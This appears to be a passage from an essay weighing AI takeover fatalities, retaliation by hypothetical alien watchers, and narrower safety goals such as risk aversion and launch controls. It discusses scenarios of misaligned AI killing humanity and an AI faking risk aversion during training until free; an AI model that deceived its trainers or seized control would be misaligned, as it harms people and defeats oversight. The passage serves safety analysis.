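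Misalignment lowers the risk from retaliation because the AI may already have killed people whom a strike would otherwise kill. This doesn't make misalignment safer. The table adds the deaths that the AI causes, for three different chances of surviving the AI. It assumes that an aligned AI kills nobody and that a strike kills everyone who is left.

| | The AI kills everyone | Retaliation kills the survivors | Total |
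|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned, 5 per cent chance of surviving it | 95 per cent | 0.07 per cent | 95.1 per cent |
| Misaligned, 30 per cent chance of surviving it | 70 per cent | 0.4 per cent | 70.4 per cent |
| Misaligned, 75 per cent chance of surviving it | 25 per cent | 1.0 per cent | 26.0 per cent |
| Aligned | 0 | 0.9 per cent | 0.9 per cent |

A misaligned AI exposes humans to more danger from retaliation than an aligned one only if humans have at least a 68 per cent chance of surviving the misaligned AI itself. But the aligned AI is far safer overall in every row.

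Yudkowsky and Soares would put the chance of survival close to zero. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that it is "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone", most probably by consuming the Earth for resources. They are willing to discuss stranger scenarios but think that none should distract from this one. They also doubt that an AI would care about people even slightly, and in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* they describe caring about us in the right way as a narrow target.

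*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* is less pessimistic. It estimates about a 25 per cent chance of human extinction after a takeover, and expects about half of all people to die. The main reason is that sparing humans might delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and would probably use less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. An AI that cared about people even slightly might accept this. One commenter objected that a billionth of those resources could still be a whole galaxy, and that an AI with only a slight preference for saving Earth would rather have the galaxy. This is a good objection if the AI has a linear goal.

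*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* also mentions that aliens who care about humans might compensate the AI for keeping humans alive. Human survival would then be more likely where other powers are within reach, so multiplying the two probabilities, as the table does, would understate the danger to survivors. But an AI that spared humans because of its neighbours would probably also be careful not to provoke those neighbours, which would lower *m*.

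Even without these complications, retaliation is a small part of the case for alignment. It adds at most 2.1 percentage points, less than a tenth of the optimistic estimate of 25 per cent for the chance that the AI itself kills everyone. A much higher probability of watchers could change that ratio, but only if the gap between *m* and *a* were also large.

A strike would also do the most harm if alignment has succeeded, because people would lose their lives and the future the AI was building for them. Few would regret losing a galaxy that a misaligned AI had filled with paperclips.

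### Full alignment or something narrower

Anyone worried only about retaliation could aim for less than full alignment and just try to make AIs less likely to expand openly, whatever else they wanted. If developers could lower *m* from 50 to 10 per cent, the risk with a misaligned AI would fall from 1.3 to about 0.5 per cent, below the 0.9 per cent risk with the aligned AI.

#### Modest goals

Modest goals look like the most direct way to do this. In an essay for Forethought, Thornley and MacAskill give several reasons to think that training AIs to be risk-averse about resources would be easier than fully aligning them. Developers often can't tell whether an AI that has written millions of lines of code followed their instructions, but they can calculate exactly which gamble a risk-averse agent should choose. The target is also broad, since an AI that has learned to want paperclips instead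 of following instructions still counts as risk-averse if it doesn't want them enough to gamble everything on them. The attitude may also be quick to learn, so an AI might acquire it before it was sophisticated enough to resist. Thornley and MacAskill cite an experiment in which the language model GPT-4o learned to make risk-averse choices from only 32 examples.

An AI that was already ambitious and deceptive during training could fake risk aversion until it was free. There is also limited evidence that risk aversion carries over to enormous stakes. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* tests this on Qwen3-8B, a small model very far from superintelligence.

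The AI's preferences also have to be much more precise in space than on Earth. Thornley and MacAskill need only a general tendency to prefer a likely salary to an unlikely rebellion, so roughly the right preferences would do. In space, roughly the right preferences could still include a weak linear desire for resources, which is enough to make the AI resource-hungry at that scale.

Training an AI to be risk-averse can also make it impatient. When Dhoot and colleagues trained four models to have a risk-averse character, all four became more inclined to choose immediate rewards. An impatient AI would care less about a strike thousands of years away. That would matter little if the AI really was content with what it had, but if its risk aversion failed, its impatience would remove a second reason for restraint. Qwen models also took on the character much less fully than Gemma models did, and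 the largest Gemma model became too cautious, turning down gambles that an AI with the target attitude would accept.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject a related proposal, making the AI lazy, in *Can we just make it lazy?* They expect companies to avoid lazy AIs because customers want hard-working ones, and say that nobody knows how to give an AI any goal that would reliably survive the step to superintelligence. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* they distinguish being lazy from being easily satisfied. A lazy person who found a helpful genie might still ask it to wipe out malaria, and a more capable AI can change far more of the world with the same effort. This objection is weaker against Thornley and MacAskill, who want to limit what the AI gains from resources, not how hard it works. The doubt about reliability applies to their proposal too, but at least as much to full alignment.

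An AI with a modest goal could also leave other stars alone but still destroy us. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even an AI that can be fully satisfied may need a whole solar system first. Humans have plenty of land elsewhere but still destroy chimpanzee habitat, because they can use both. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* supports giving AIs the small things they want, but accepts that AIs vastly more powerful than humanity would still be at high risk of taking control.

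#### Caution and control

Caution about irreversible acts would cover more. Launching self-copying probes and killing everyone on Earth are both irreversible, so an AI that truly held back from such acts would be safer for humans and less provocative to any civilizations watching. It would also lose little by waiting, since the stars will be there for billions of years. But it is hard to specify which acts the AI should avoid. Almost every large project changes something forever, so an AI that refused them all would be useless. To judge for itself which changes mattered, it would need much of the good judgement that full alignment is supposed to provide.

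Limits on replication are easier to specify. Governments could forbid the launch of self-copying probes or limit how many generations they can produce. A misaligned superintelligence that had taken over could ignore such rules, so they would do little to lower *m*. They would mostly restrain people and the AIs that obey them. If the rules cut *a* from 30 to 5 per cent, the risk with an aligned AI would fall from 0.9 to about 0.4 per cent. That reduction is larger than the 0.4-point gap between misaligned and aligned AIs in the same example.

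For developers, the reason to pursue full alignment is what a misaligned AI would do on Earth, and watchers barely affect that decision. Modest goals are worth adding in case alignment fails. Launch controls are worth having even if alignment succeeds, because people would then have the most to lose from a strike, and an obedient superintelligence could give them the means to provoke one.
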